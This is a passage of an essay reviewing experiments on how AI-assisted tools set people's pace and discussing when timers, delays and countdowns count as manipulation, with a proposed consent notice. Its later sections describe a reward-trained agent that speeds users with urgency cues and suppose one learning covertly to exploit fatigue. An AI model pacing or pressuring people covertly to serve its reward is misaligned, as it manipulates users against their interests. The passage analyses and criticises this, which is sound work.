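The second part is harder to meet. It holds if people tend to talk themselves out of good advice when given longer to consider it, or if they have nothing to add, but not if they need the time to catch a confident mistake.

Here is an invented example with equal numbers of high- and low-confidence cases and an average of 17.5 seconds per case.

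| Time given | Accuracy, low-confidence cases | Accuracy, high-confidence cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 seconds for every case | 65% | 89% | 77% |
| 25 seconds if confidence is low, 10 if high | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 seconds if confidence is low, 25 if high | 60% | 88% | 74% |

The rule gains three points without using any more time. But if ten seconds is too short to read a case properly, and accuracy on the high-confidence cases drops to 82%, the rule scores 76%, slightly worse than treating every case alike. The second part of the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as hurrying people through confident cases loses less accuracy than the extra time gains elsewhere.

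Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule on 479 people. This time the AI lacked three pieces of information that people could see, so people had something to contribute. One group worked alone with 25 seconds per case. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions and had an average of 17.5 seconds per case. The time was constant for one group, random for another, and set by the rule for the other two, one of which also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

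Overall accuracy hardly varied, at 61.9% for people alone, 61.5% with constant time, 61.1% with random time, 61.0% with the rule and 61.9% with the rule plus the label. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the group with the rule plus the label got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 36.2% to 37.5% in the other groups with AI and 61.8% for people alone. The rule plus the label therefore recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice, and part of that recovery may have come from the label.

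No group saw the label with constant time, so the experiment cannot separate the label's effect from that of the timing rule. The rule alone did not help, and it may have damaged trust. People in that group agreed with the AI on only 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with about 88% under constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that long waits on the AI's weakest cases made it seem worse than it was. If so, people were treating the pace as a sign of the AI's quality, and a short explanation stopped them from misreading it.

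### Opening a chatbot early or late

In writing and studying tasks, which take minutes rather than seconds, researchers have varied when people can use a chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine that they sat on a city council. A company that had contaminated the water was offering a settlement, and participants had to read seven documents and write an essay explaining whether to accept it. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use the chatbot during the first third of that time, the last third, throughout or not at all.

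Essays earned points for valid arguments, referring to documents and assessing whether sources were trustworthy. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. The decision had no correct answer, so the score measures the quality of the written reasoning.

| Chatbot access | Average essay score, 10 minutes | Average essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
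| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of chatbot access clearly depended on the time available (p < 0.001 for the interaction), but the differences between individual groups are less certain. With 10 minutes, people with early access scored higher than those with late access, but their lead over people with no chatbot was not significant. With 30 minutes, people who started with the chatbot scored about a point lower than people who started alone, but none of those differences was significant after correction for comparing every pair of groups. These results are too weak to show that early access harmed essays when people had ample time.

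The evidence that continuous chatbot access harmed memory is firmer. Among people given 30 minutes, those with continuous access recalled the main ideas of about 2.0 of the seven documents, significantly fewer than the 3.0 recalled by those with no chatbot. People who got the chatbot for the last ten minutes wrote about as many arguments as people without it, but their essays were less one-sided.

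The extra twenty minutes raised essay scores by 3.9 points for people who got the chatbot late and 3.0 for people who never had it, but by only 1.2 for people who had it throughout. People who began with the chatbot used more of its arguments and added hardly any more of their own when they had longer. An operator who gives people more time without changing when the AI appears may see little improvement.

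Zhi and colleagues fixed their schedules in advance, but in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) trained a program to choose when to open a chatbot for each student. Like Xu and Zhang, they used reinforcement learning on simulated people, in this case students based on a pilot with nine real ones. While a student read short texts and answered questions, the program tracked failed attempts, time spent and whether the student had used AI on earlier texts. It then either kept the chatbot locked or unlocked it for the rest of that text. The reward favoured finishing the task, saving time, opening the chatbot after a struggle and alternating between texts with and without AI, and it penalised opening the chatbot too early.

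The researchers tested 105 students. After an unrelated drawing game, all the students answered more questions without AI, eight of which counted. Those who had used AI at times set by the program averaged 5.11 correct answers, compared with 4.03 for those who had unrestricted access (p = 0.014, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). The students with timed access also judged more accurately which of their answers were right. The program added almost no time, with students taking 2.24 minutes per task compared with 2.19 for those with unrestricted access.

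Yet students who never had the chatbot averaged 5.25. The program avoided most of the harm of unrestricted access, but it did not make students learn more than they would have without AI. It may have worked mainly by limiting how much students used the chatbot. Students in its group averaged 2.5 requests, compared with 11.3 under unrestricted access, and 43% of its group never used the chatbot. Opening the chatbot equally often at random moments might have worked just as well.

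The comparison also provides weaker evidence than 105 independent participants would, because there were only nine workshop sessions and everyone in a session had the same kind of access. A noisy room or an unusually enthusiastic group would have affected a whole session, but the analysis treated each student as independent. Even a slight resemblance between students in the same session (a correlation of 0.05, say) would reduce the test statistic from 2.5 to about 2.0, which would no longer be convincing with so few sessions.

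### Slow replies and deliberate friction

A chatbot can also slow people down by taking longer to reply. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made 240 people wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The same model wrote all the replies. On a seven-point scale, people rated them 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the replies significantly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

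The waits affected people's opinions of the replies far more than their behavior. People sent about as many requests and copied about as much text at every speed. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only five people described using the time to plan or reread. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's work was more accurate. An artificial delay that makes the same answer seem more thoughtful could even make people less critical of that answer, although trust ratings did not differ significantly in this experiment.

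*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six more demanding obstacles on 24 people writing paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. One, the timer lockout, showed the chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time. Another required prompts of at least 20 words, and a third made the chatbot respond only with questions. All six made people take longer and increased their workload and their sense that the writing was their own.

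The designs added a lot of time for such short pieces. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with a minimum prompt length. People took longer on average with each of the six designs than they did writing without AI. They called the timer lockout "a waste of time" and said it distracted them from developing ideas. Some met the minimum prompt length by typing strings of repeated letters.

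Of the chatbots, the one that only asked questions improved memory most. People later recalled 78% of what they had written with it, compared with 38% for the ordinary chatbot and 88% when they wrote alone. Chen and Gero did not test the accuracy of people's decisions, so their results show more involvement rather than better judgment. They also considered adding a long wait before each reply, but dropped the idea because it seemed punitive in a quick exchange.

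Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) did measure judgment in *Who Thinks First?*, using a version of the matched-partner test that Xu and Zhang's experiment lacked. They had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. One group had a standard chatbot from the start, and another had no AI. A third group began with a tutor-like assistant and got the standard chatbot only once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. For each person in a fourth group, the chatbot opened at the moment it had opened for someone in the third group, regardless of what the person had done so far. Everyone then judged, without AI, whether eight passages on the same topic contained errors.

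Overall accuracy on the passages ranged from 61.6% to 66.4%, with no significant differences between groups. Once they had spotted an error, people who had to earn the chatbot were better at naming its type than those with the standard one (90% against 78%). The advantage was not significant across all the flawed passages, including those where people missed the error.

People who had earned access to the chatbot showed a clearer gain in speed. They finished judging in 17.4 minutes, compared with 22.2 for people with the standard chatbot and 20.3 for people on the matched schedule. But they spent 4.8 minutes longer writing than people with the standard chatbot, so their total time was almost the same, and they reported more effort. Timing access according to what a writer had done therefore seemed to save a few minutes of judging compared with the same delay applied regardless of their work,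 but it did not make people more accurate.

Even that advantage over the matched schedule is uncertain. Su and colleagues recruited the matched group after the other three, so they didn't randomly assign people among all four. Differences between the two rounds of recruitment could explain some of the 2.9 minutes. A software fault also kept 14 of the matched group's 94 members from ever getting the chatbot at the scheduled time.

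### Choosing the help instead of the time

The strongest evidence that an adaptive system can raise accuracy comes from one that adjusts the type of help people get, but not their time. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained programs to choose the help for each decision, based partly on the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition. The options included no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice on request.

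The researchers gave 142 people randomly chosen types of help while they made decisions about prescribing exercise. They then used records of those sessions to work out which type of help worked best in which circumstances. Some of the resulting programs were designed to make decisions more accurate, and others to help people learn.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who worked with the accuracy programs made significantly more accurate decisions than those who received other kinds of support. They also achieved complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Learning was harder to improve, as people learned more from the learning program than from the accuracy program only in the first experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition.

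Unlike Xu and Zhang's agent, the accuracy programs were rewarded for correct decisions and learned from real people's choices, including the mistakes people made with each type of help. The same method could be used to choose delays if someone first recorded how different delays affected people's errors. The program could also choose no delay, which might usually turn out to be the best option.

### What the gains cost

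In these experiments, a change in time alone improved accuracy only for people who would otherwise have answered before they had thought enough. These were either rapid guessers in tests and surveys or people who had just ten seconds to check an AI's prediction. None of these experiments shows that a forced wait makes people more accurate when they are already working carefully at their own pace. Among people using AI, changing the order or type of help produced larger or more consistent gains, but some of these gains disappear when those people are compared with people who had no AI.

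Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much time each extra correct answer takes. Giving people 25 seconds instead of 10 on all 36 cases adds nine minutes and helps them catch about 1.5 more of the eight planted errors, or one error for every six extra minutes. Slowing only the people and puzzles that need it seems to take less time. In Swaroop and colleagues' mixed group, advice after a first answer took about 23 seconds longer than advice first under time pressure. If it raises accuracy by 15 percentage points for those people and puzzles, each extra correct answer takes about two and a half minutes. The tasks differ, and the second figure depends on an exploratory result and on average times for everyone in the group. Either amount of time would be easy to justify for a medical scan but not for a practice sum.

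## When is steering a person's pace manipulation?

A timer or a delay can be worth the time it takes and still be an objectionable way to treat someone. The usual objection is that it is manipulation, meaning influence that is wrong because of how it works on a person's decision-making. People disagree about which kinds of influence that covers. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what manipulation is and what its moral status is. Four existing definitions differ on which common ways of setting the pace count as manipulation, and they differ most on the timed bar that Xu and Zhang showed to students.

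### Four definitions

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions, in contrast to persuasion and coercion, which are both open. Suppose the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that long summer evenings bring in customers, or offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can weigh the argument or the money and refuse. She can also threaten to fire anyone who leaves, which is coercion, because it removes every other acceptable option. In all these cases the staff understand their situation and make the decision themselves. But if she makes that threat without the power to carry it out, she is manipulating them, because the choice they think they face doesn't exist.

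Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses such as guilt, insecurity or a cognitive bias, and software can target the weaknesses of one person. A shorter companion article, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes both targeting and exploitation in its definition of manipulation. The definition in the longer article requires only that the influence be hidden. In that account, exploiting a weakness is the means of manipulation, and close targeting makes it more worrying.

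An influence that people can see still counts as hidden if it undermines assumptions they can normally rely on. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets are an open influence, because smokers can guess that health officials want to put them off smoking with facts and disgust. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to move people from smoking to drinking, Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden. Nobody has to explain the psychology of disgust for the influence to be open, but its purpose has to be roughly what it appears to be.

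The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees. Subliminal advertising bypasses deliberation altogether, while a slanted description of a mortgage only biases it. Even true information can be manipulative if it makes one feature seem more important than it is.

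In a later book, *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers everything and plans to offer two. In an interview from the same year, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he defines manipulation more narrowly, for commercial cases, as trickery that makes it very hard for people to deliberate. In the book's *Epilogue*, he links some of the worst cases to covert or hidden influences, so the two approaches overlap on much of what is most objectionable.

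According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, as Susser and colleagues summarize him, good decision-making requires true beliefs, desires for things we have reason to want, and emotions that fit the situation. A manipulator pushes one of these away from its ideal, for instance by provoking fear where there is little to be afraid of. Noggle judges the push by what the manipulator believes to be ideal. The philosopher Anne Barnhill accepts the rest of the account but judges the push by the target's own interests.

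The last definition describes manipulation as careless influence. The influencer picks a method because it produces the result they want, without caring whether it shows the person a reason to act that way. This definition is a response to the hidden-influence view, and it allows for manipulation that isn't hidden.

### Five ways to set the pace

The table applies the four definitions to five cases. "Harmless" means that nothing happens when the bar fills up.

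| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed reflection | Departure from ideals | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true deadline | No | No, unless it leaves too little time to think | No, if the urgency fits the stakes | No, if the consequence is the reason the operator wants people to act on |
| A harmless bar that people race, knowing it is harmless | No, if its purpose is clear | To some degree | Yes, if it creates more urgency than the task calls for | Yes, if the operator cares only about speed |
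| A clock secretly running at the wrong rate | Yes | Deception, a closely related wrong | Yes | Yes |
| An announced ten-second wait before a risky choice | No | No | No | No, if its aim is to let people think |
| Cues timed so that people cannot get used to them | Yes, if people don't know why the timing varies | Yes, and more than with a constant bar | Yes | Yes, if the operator cares only about speed |

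A true deadline gives people a reason to hurry. Someone who will lose money by answering late can weigh that loss against the risk of a mistake, and deciding to be late is an understandable choice. The deadline may still be unfair or foolish. An operator might penalize lateness only to extract more work, and a limit of a second or two can leave no time to think. On the hidden-influence view, such a deadline is a harsh incentive, or coercion if the penalty is bad enough, rather than manipulation. Under Sunstein's definition it could still be manipulation, because even an openly announced limit can prevent the reflection that a decision needs.

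*Improving work productivity by controlling the time rate displayed by the virtual clock* (Yuki Ban and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which controlling the rate of a clock made people more productive without their noticing. Xu and Zhang mention it as a precedent for their own work, alongside systems that regulate emotion by playing people a false heartbeat.

Suppose a reviewer decides to give each case two minutes, but her clock gains six minutes an hour. When it shows that two minutes have passed, she moves on after only about 109 seconds. She has thought carefully about how long a case deserves, but she unknowingly spends less time than she chose. She also has no way to resist, because checking the clock more often only makes her follow it more closely. Susser and colleagues would count this as manipulation even though her reasoning is sound, since people can be manipulated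 and still decide rationally. Sunstein would call it deception, which means intentionally causing false beliefs, and he treats deception as generally wrong. A clock that secretly ran slow to make people more careful would be equally deceptive.

The announced wait passes all four tests, but it is a very mild form of coercion because it prevents people from answering for ten seconds. Sunstein notes that many people object to coercion for someone's own good, either because people usually know what suits them or because they have a right to make their own mistakes. Anyone who has already thought the choice through can fairly complain that the wait is patronizing. But they know about the wait, can use the time as they like, and can still make the same choice afterward.

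Manipulators also use friction that gets in people's way, which Sunstein calls "sludge". Whether a wait is manipulative depends on where the operator puts it. A ten-second wait before confirming a large transfer gives someone time to notice a fraud. The same wait before cancelling a subscription, with none before renewing it, makes cancelling more tiresome than renewing. The operator can label both waits "Take a moment to think", but the label misrepresents the purpose of the second.

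The unpredictable cues are harder to classify. Xu and Zhang thought that random bars worked because people could not get used to them. But a student who has learned over fifty questions that the bar means nothing is sensible to stop feeling urgency. A schedule designed to prevent this keeps the urgency going without a reason. That makes it worse than a constant bar on both Noggle's and Sunstein's accounts, because it works against the person's own correction. The experiments give only weak evidence that the method works, but the operator's aim is the same whether or not it succeeds.

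On the hidden-influence view, whether the bars are manipulative depends on what students know. Students can see that the bars are irregular, but they may not realize that the irregularity is meant to stop them from adjusting. If the operator told them, the influence would no longer be hidden, but it might also become weaker, which raises a question about disclosure and consent.

### Racing a bar that does nothing

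The students who raced the bar could see it plainly and knew that it carried no penalty, and nothing about it was false. Yet it gave them no further reason to hurry. Xu and Zhang did use speed to break ties in accuracy when they ranked students for pay, but beating the bar earned nothing in itself.

Xu and Zhang chose a bar instead of a clock so that people would feel urgency without focusing on the exact time. With a clock, a student could have seen that she had spent nine seconds on a sum and used that to decide whether to carry on. A bar that restarts every five seconds still creates pressure but gives her little of the information she needs to plan.

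Susser and colleagues defend the hidden-influence view against cases like this. In their example, friends parade fine martinis in front of a martini lover who should not be drinking. Susser and colleagues argue that the friends have not manipulated him. If he truly can't resist, his friends have coerced him. If he can resist but doesn't, he has acted on a bad reason, but the choice was still his own because he knew what they were doing and could take it into account. Susser and colleagues say the same about open guilt trips.

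This fits the case of the martini better than the case of the students trying to beat the bar. The drinker has a reason to drink the martini, because he wants it, but that reason isn't good enough. The students had no such reason to beat the bar. They weren't coerced either, because they were free to ignore it. Calling this persuasion by a bad reason is a stretch, since they knew that nothing depended on beating the bar.

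Part of the influence may also be hidden. A student can see the bar and know that she feels rushed without noticing that she has begun to settle for less evidence. Susser and colleagues don't require people to understand an influence in that much detail, and they would probably say that students can easily guess what a timer is for. But they don't count open influences as manipulation because people can take them into account, and a student can't correct for an effect she can't detect.

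Susser and colleagues are more critical of a similar device used on Uber drivers. As a driver tried to log off, the app might show a message such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure was arbitrary, and they describe such messages as attempts to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. The timed bar also sets an arbitrary goal, once every five seconds. Both the message and the bar are visible, so the message can be hidden influence only if drivers don't realize why the app shows that figure. By the same reasoning, the bar is hidden influence for any student who takes it for a neutral display of time.

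Sunstein's definition seems better suited to the bar, because it allows for influence that is open and only slightly manipulative. But people rarely reflect on how long to spend on a sum. They work until they have an answer, so a bar that changes their speed may not bypass any reflection. Sunstein concedes that the definition may not cover cases like this, in which someone uses non-rational means to alter a judgment that is properly automatic.

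A person can reflect on how long to think and on what to answer. The bar changes how long people think without offering them a reason. It also cuts short their reflection on the answer if it leads them to weigh less evidence, but the students' accuracy results are too imprecise to settle whether it does. This hardly matters for practice sums, because Sunstein's word "sufficiently" refers to the question at hand, and a subtraction needs little reflection. The same bar above a consent form for surgery would be far more manipulative, because that decision deserves slow thought and a small loss of reflection could be serious.

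On Noggle's account, whether the bar was manipulative also depends on the student. Some urgency was appropriate, since the researchers had asked students to be quick once they were sure of being accurate. The bar may have brought a daydreaming student's urgency closer to the appropriate level, but a student already working as fast as accuracy allowed had no reason to feel more urgency. The same bar could therefore manipulate one person and help another, and a system that receives only response times cannot tell a daydreamer from someone working carefully.

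The harmless bar is best described as mildly manipulative. The hidden-influence view explains most clearly what is wrong with the crooked clock, but it gives too much weight to the bar's visibility, since pressure can still affect people who see that it is empty.

### Pressure in plain sight

Judges dealt with open pressure to decide quickly long before adaptive software existed. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court considered the resignation of Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher. Police had arrested him on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime, and by the time they had questioned, booked and released him, he had gone about forty hours without sleep. The district superintendent and his school's principal then came to his apartment. According to Odorizzi, they said they were there to help him, that he had no time to consult a lawyer,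 and that if he didn't resign immediately, the district would fire him and publicize the case. He signed, and after the criminal charges were dismissed, he tried to get his job back.

The court found no duress, because the district was legally entitled to start dismissal proceedings. But it held that Odorizzi's account, if proven, might amount to undue influence, which lets a person undo an agreement. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". This requires both an especially susceptible person, as Odorizzi was after two days without sleep, and excessive pressure from the stronger side.

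The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure:

- discussing the matter at an unusual or inappropriate time;
- completing it in an unusual place;
- insisting that the person finish at once;
- heavily stressing the bad consequences of delay;
- using several persuaders against one person;
- the absence of independent advisers for that person;
- saying that there is no time to consult an adviser or lawyer.

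Three of the seven are ways of hurrying someone. No single sign is enough, but several together may make the persuasion excessive.

The officials did not hide their influence on Odorizzi. He knew who wanted his signature and what they threatened to do if he didn't sign. Susser and colleagues could reply that he was coerced, since coercion in the moral sense can be broader than legal duress. But the court's description does not depend on the threat alone. It also covers rushing a tired person into a decision before they can weigh it. Sunstein lists undue influence among the legal doctrines that raise concerns related to manipulation.

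A student doing sums is in a very different position from Odorizzi. She has signed nothing, and she can ignore the bar without penalty. A lending app could put a borrower in a position much more like his. It might offer a loan at midnight with a five-minute countdown, warn that the terms will vanish at zero, and have no button for saving the offer to show someone else. An adaptive version might hold the offer back until the borrower's slowing responses suggested tiredness. The borrower would see the offer, the countdown and the warning, but not the reason for the timing.

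### What operators can say in their defense

Operators can point out that every interface has some pace. A page loads quickly or slowly, and the next question appears at once or after a pause. Sunstein (2025) argues more generally in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* that people always choose in some setting, or "choice architecture", which always affects them, so objecting to choice architecture as such is pointless. He argues that critics should object to particular nudges, which are features of the setting that predictably change behavior without forbidding any option or changing incentives much.

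That is right, but the objections to particular timers still stand. Students in Xu and Zhang's experiment did half of their questions with no bar, so the pressure was avoidable. A page that happens to load slowly also differs from a delay that somebody chose in order to change what people do. Susser and colleagues argue that people expect and can tolerate accidental influences on their decisions, but do not expect deliberate meddling. The defense does show that leaving the pace alone is also a choice. A test designer who knows that many students guess without reading, and who could show an open warning that would stop some of them, can't claim to be neutral by leaving it out.

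Another defense is that the system's timing serves the person's own goal. A student who wants to answer correctly has less reason to object if the timing helps her do so. This matters a great deal on Noggle's account, because an influence that brings someone's attention and emotions closer to what the task requires does not push them away from any ideal.

On the hidden-influence view, people can be manipulated even toward a goal they share. In a second martini story from Susser and colleagues, a woman plans an evening of drinking but agrees that she really shouldn't. Her friends, knowing that she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, but her friends have still manipulated her because they secretly shaped her reasons. Susser and colleagues explain that this matters because people care about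 making decisions as well as about how the decisions turn out. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

How much people care about setting their own pace depends on the decision. Few people think the time they take over a subtraction expresses who they are, and most would not mind some help with it. Choosing how long to think before accepting a job or agreeing to an operation is more like choosing one's own furniture, Scanlon's example, or more important still. The defense that the system and the user share a goal is therefore strongest for routine tasks, but it works only if they do share one. Xu and Zhang asked students to put accuracy first but rewarded their agent only for saving time, so the system and the students did not share a goal in the relevant sense.

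Operators who slow people down have a better argument than those who hurry them. Waiting gives people more opportunity to reflect than hurrying does, so slowing them down should raise less suspicion. This follows almost directly from Sunstein's definition of manipulation, and the drift-diffusion model also supports it.

But whether a system hurries people or slows them down doesn't determine whether it manipulates them. A passenger who shouts that the car is about to crash hurries the driver, and Sunstein gives this kind of warning as a clear example of influence that is not manipulative, because it tells the driver something true and important. Slowing people down can also mislead them, as when Tan and colleagues' artificial delays made a chatbot's replies seem more thoughtful. An operator who adds a delay to create that impression comes close to the crooked clock example, because the delay,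 though real, gives people a false belief about the answer they are waiting for.

Slowing someone down should be presumed acceptable when the person knows about the wait, it applies equally to every option, and it doesn't falsely suggest that the system is working. Hurrying someone needs a reason that the operator could state on the screen, such as "The patient needs an answer in two minutes." "People answer faster when they see this bar" explains why the operator would want the bar, but it gives the person no reason to speed up.

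### Can a good outcome excuse the means?

Some manipulation may be justified. Sunstein argues for defining manipulation first and judging it afterwards, so a doctor who manipulates a patient out of a dangerous habit may still have done the right thing. On this approach manipulation is presumptively wrong, as lying is, but a strong enough reason can outweigh the presumption. Others call conduct manipulation only if it is wrong overall, so they would have to say that a doctor who did the right thing did not manipulate the patient. The disagreement is partly verbal, but Sunstein's usage has the advantage of keeping the harm to the patient in view even when the benefit is larger.

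Susser and colleagues agree that manipulation can be justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but think Sunstein's definition makes it hard to call a justified act manipulation. They argue that if tricking the kidnapper is justified, the trick must have engaged the kidnapper's reflection "sufficiently", and so it was not manipulation. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote, where he explains that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection and deliberation are involved, not whether the act is justified. The reply works, but someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough, and people with different values will set the level differently.

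How much a good outcome can excuse manipulation depends on why manipulation is wrong. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons. The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, even if things turn out well. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of the people affected, who usually know best what is good for them. For a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. According to Sunstein, the rule can go badly wrong when the manipulator is well informed and sincerely cares about the other person's welfare.

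Operators who steer people's pace seldom meet that description. To be well informed, an operator would have to know whether a person is dawdling or thinking on a particular case, and response times alone don't show which. Operators also often gain from speed in ways that the person does not. The benefit would also have to be real. The adaptive bar saved students about 30 seconds per hundred questions, and nobody showed that it made them more accurate. That benefit is too small to outweigh even a minor wrong, although it may justify a bar that people knowingly choose to use.

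Another reason the excuse will rarely be needed is that the measures were visible in the experiments where a change in time alone improved accuracy. These measures included warnings to rapid guessers and longer periods for checking an AI's predictions. An operator who wants to justify a hidden method has to show that it achieves something an open one can't, and none of these experiments gives an example. The best candidates are emergencies. If a dispatcher tends to panic at the sight of a clock, a supervisor might hide it during a call without asking first. But the supervisor could still explain the policy during training, and the dispatcher could agree to it in advance.

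### Does learning from behavior add a wrong?

A simple timer and a trained agent can show the same bar on a screen, but they differ in how they came to show it at that moment. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll, Alan Chan and colleagues ask whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether its influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. Because it is unclear whether software can intend anything, they judge intent by whether the system behaves as if it were pursuing the incentive. Their proposed definition of manipulation requires incentive, intent in this behavioral sense, and covertness, but not harm.

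Xu and Zhang's agent had an incentive to speed people up, since every second it saved increased its reward. It also meets the behavioral test for intent, because training strengthened whichever schedules made the simulated person faster, so the speedup was the reason for the bars. Harm is uncertain, since the accuracy results are imprecise and the reports of anxiety are mixed. Whether the influence was covert depends on what people knew. They could all see the bar, but the influence would be covert for someone who thought it appeared by chance, and not for someone who knew that a program was watching her response times and choosing when to show the bar in order to speed her up.

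A fixed timer can have a manipulative purpose, but an agent that learns can also find new weaknesses to exploit. Suppose an agent discovers that a bar works best after a run of slow answers, when people are tired and unsure. Nobody wrote that rule, and perhaps nobody knows about it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the hidden influence, so on their view this might not be manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' behavioral test would count it as manipulation, and so would the carelessness account. The carelessness account seems to describe the operator's fault most accurately, because the operator asked for speed and did not find out how the system was achieving it.

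Learning also makes influence harder to escape. People can work out what a fixed timer does and ignore it. If they ignore an adaptive one, the system can detect this from their response times and change its schedule. Susser and colleagues regard close targeting as an aggravating factor for a similar reason, since an influence that fits one person's vulnerabilities is more likely to work on that person. The worry applies only weakly to the agent that students met, because it used one general policy for everybody, it had only two options, and the experiment could not show that adapting to individuals produced the gain. It would apply more strongly to a workplace system with months of data on each employee.

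Learning from people's behavior isn't wrong in itself. A good tutor watches a student and adjusts the pace. An adaptive system can also put less pressure on people than a fixed one by leaving the bar off for those who don't need it. Buçinca and colleagues' accuracy programs learned from people's behavior which kind of help led to correct decisions. Making people careless doesn't serve that goal, but it does increase the reward of a system rewarded only for speed.

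It is hard to prove that a given person was manipulated, because that requires knowing what the person believed and what the influencer intended. Susser and colleagues therefore recommend examining instead whether the operator tried to conceal the practice, whether it was meant to exploit a weakness, and how closely it was targeted. For a trained system, much of this evidence is in writing. The reward formula records what the operator asked for, and the logs show when each cue appeared and how the person had been responding just before. An auditor who found that the cues clustered around signs of fatigue could ask the operator to explain them without first settling which definition of manipulation is right.

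## What must people be told before they can agree to be paced?

People often put themselves under time pressure. A student who sets a kitchen timer for a practice exam knows what it does and can stop it whenever she likes. Her consent could also make it acceptable for an adaptive system to pace her, provided she understands what she is agreeing to and can change her mind.

The usual conditions of valid consent come from medicine and research. The Belmont Report (1979), the basis of the US rules on research with human participants, lists three: people must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Research rules also let participants withdraw at any time without penalty.

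The kitchen timer meets these conditions without anyone trying, but an adaptive system does not. Its user can see the bar but not the rule that decides when it appears, so she depends on the operator to explain it. If the operator says only that the bar "adapts to you", she might wrongly assume that it eases off when she struggles. To agree voluntarily, she also needs an acceptable way to say no. She should be able to stop the pacing and carry on with the task. An employee who can escape the bar only by leaving her job isn't meaningfully free to withdraw.

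### What to put in a notice

Six facts could reasonably change someone's decision. The answers here are for the timed bar that Xu and Zhang showed to students.

| What a person needs to know | Answer for the timed bar |
|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the cues | A program, before each question |
| What it optimises | Shorter response times, with no weight on accuracy |
| What happens when time runs out | Nothing: the bar empties and starts again |
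| What data it uses | The last ten response times and the running average |
| Likely effects | Answers about 5% faster on average, more anxiety for some people, an unknown effect on errors |
| How to turn it off | Xu and Zhang describe no off switch |

The program's goal is the easiest of these to describe vaguely. Xu and Zhang write about improving "performance", which in their results means faster answers. Someone who would welcome help with accuracy might object to being pushed to answer faster, and "performance" could mean either. The effect on errors is also easy to misstate. An operator who promised that the bar "does not affect accuracy" would be claiming more than the experiment showed.

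A maths practice website that used the same bar, with an off button added, could show this notice:

> A bar will sometimes appear above the question. A computer program decides when to show it. We trained the program to make people answer faster. It does not check whether your answers are right. Nothing happens when the bar fills up, and you can take as long as you need. The program uses your last ten answer times and your average time. We delete these when you finish and do not show them to your teacher. In a test with students, people answered about 5% faster with the bar. Some felt more anxious. The test was too small to show whether people made a few more mistakes. You can press "Hide bar" at any time. This will not affect your marks, and your teacher will not know.

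Most adults could read this notice in about half a minute. It leaves out the neural networks and the simulated people because those details would not help anyone decide. Its promises have to be true. If the website's operators kept the times and passed them to teachers, they would have to tell students, and more students would probably decline.

People may misunderstand even a clear notice. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers told people about a nudge, then tested their understanding. In several, about half or fewer answered a simple multiple-choice question correctly. An operator should therefore ask people what happens when the bar fills up and what the program is designed to do. Those who answer incorrectly need a better explanation before they decide whether to agree.

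A short trial would also help, because a written warning about anxiety can't convey how it feels to work with the bar. Xu and Zhang gave students at least twenty practice questions, all without the bar, so students first worked with it during the experiment. Ten practice questions with the bar and ten without would let people compare the two before deciding whether to agree.

The length of a notice should depend on how much people can't see for themselves. An ordinary clock needs no consent form, and a ten-second wait needs only one line. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the current practice on websites of burying people in convoluted legal text. A notice about a pacing system written that way would inform almost nobody, even if it disclosed everything.

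### What Xu and Zhang report

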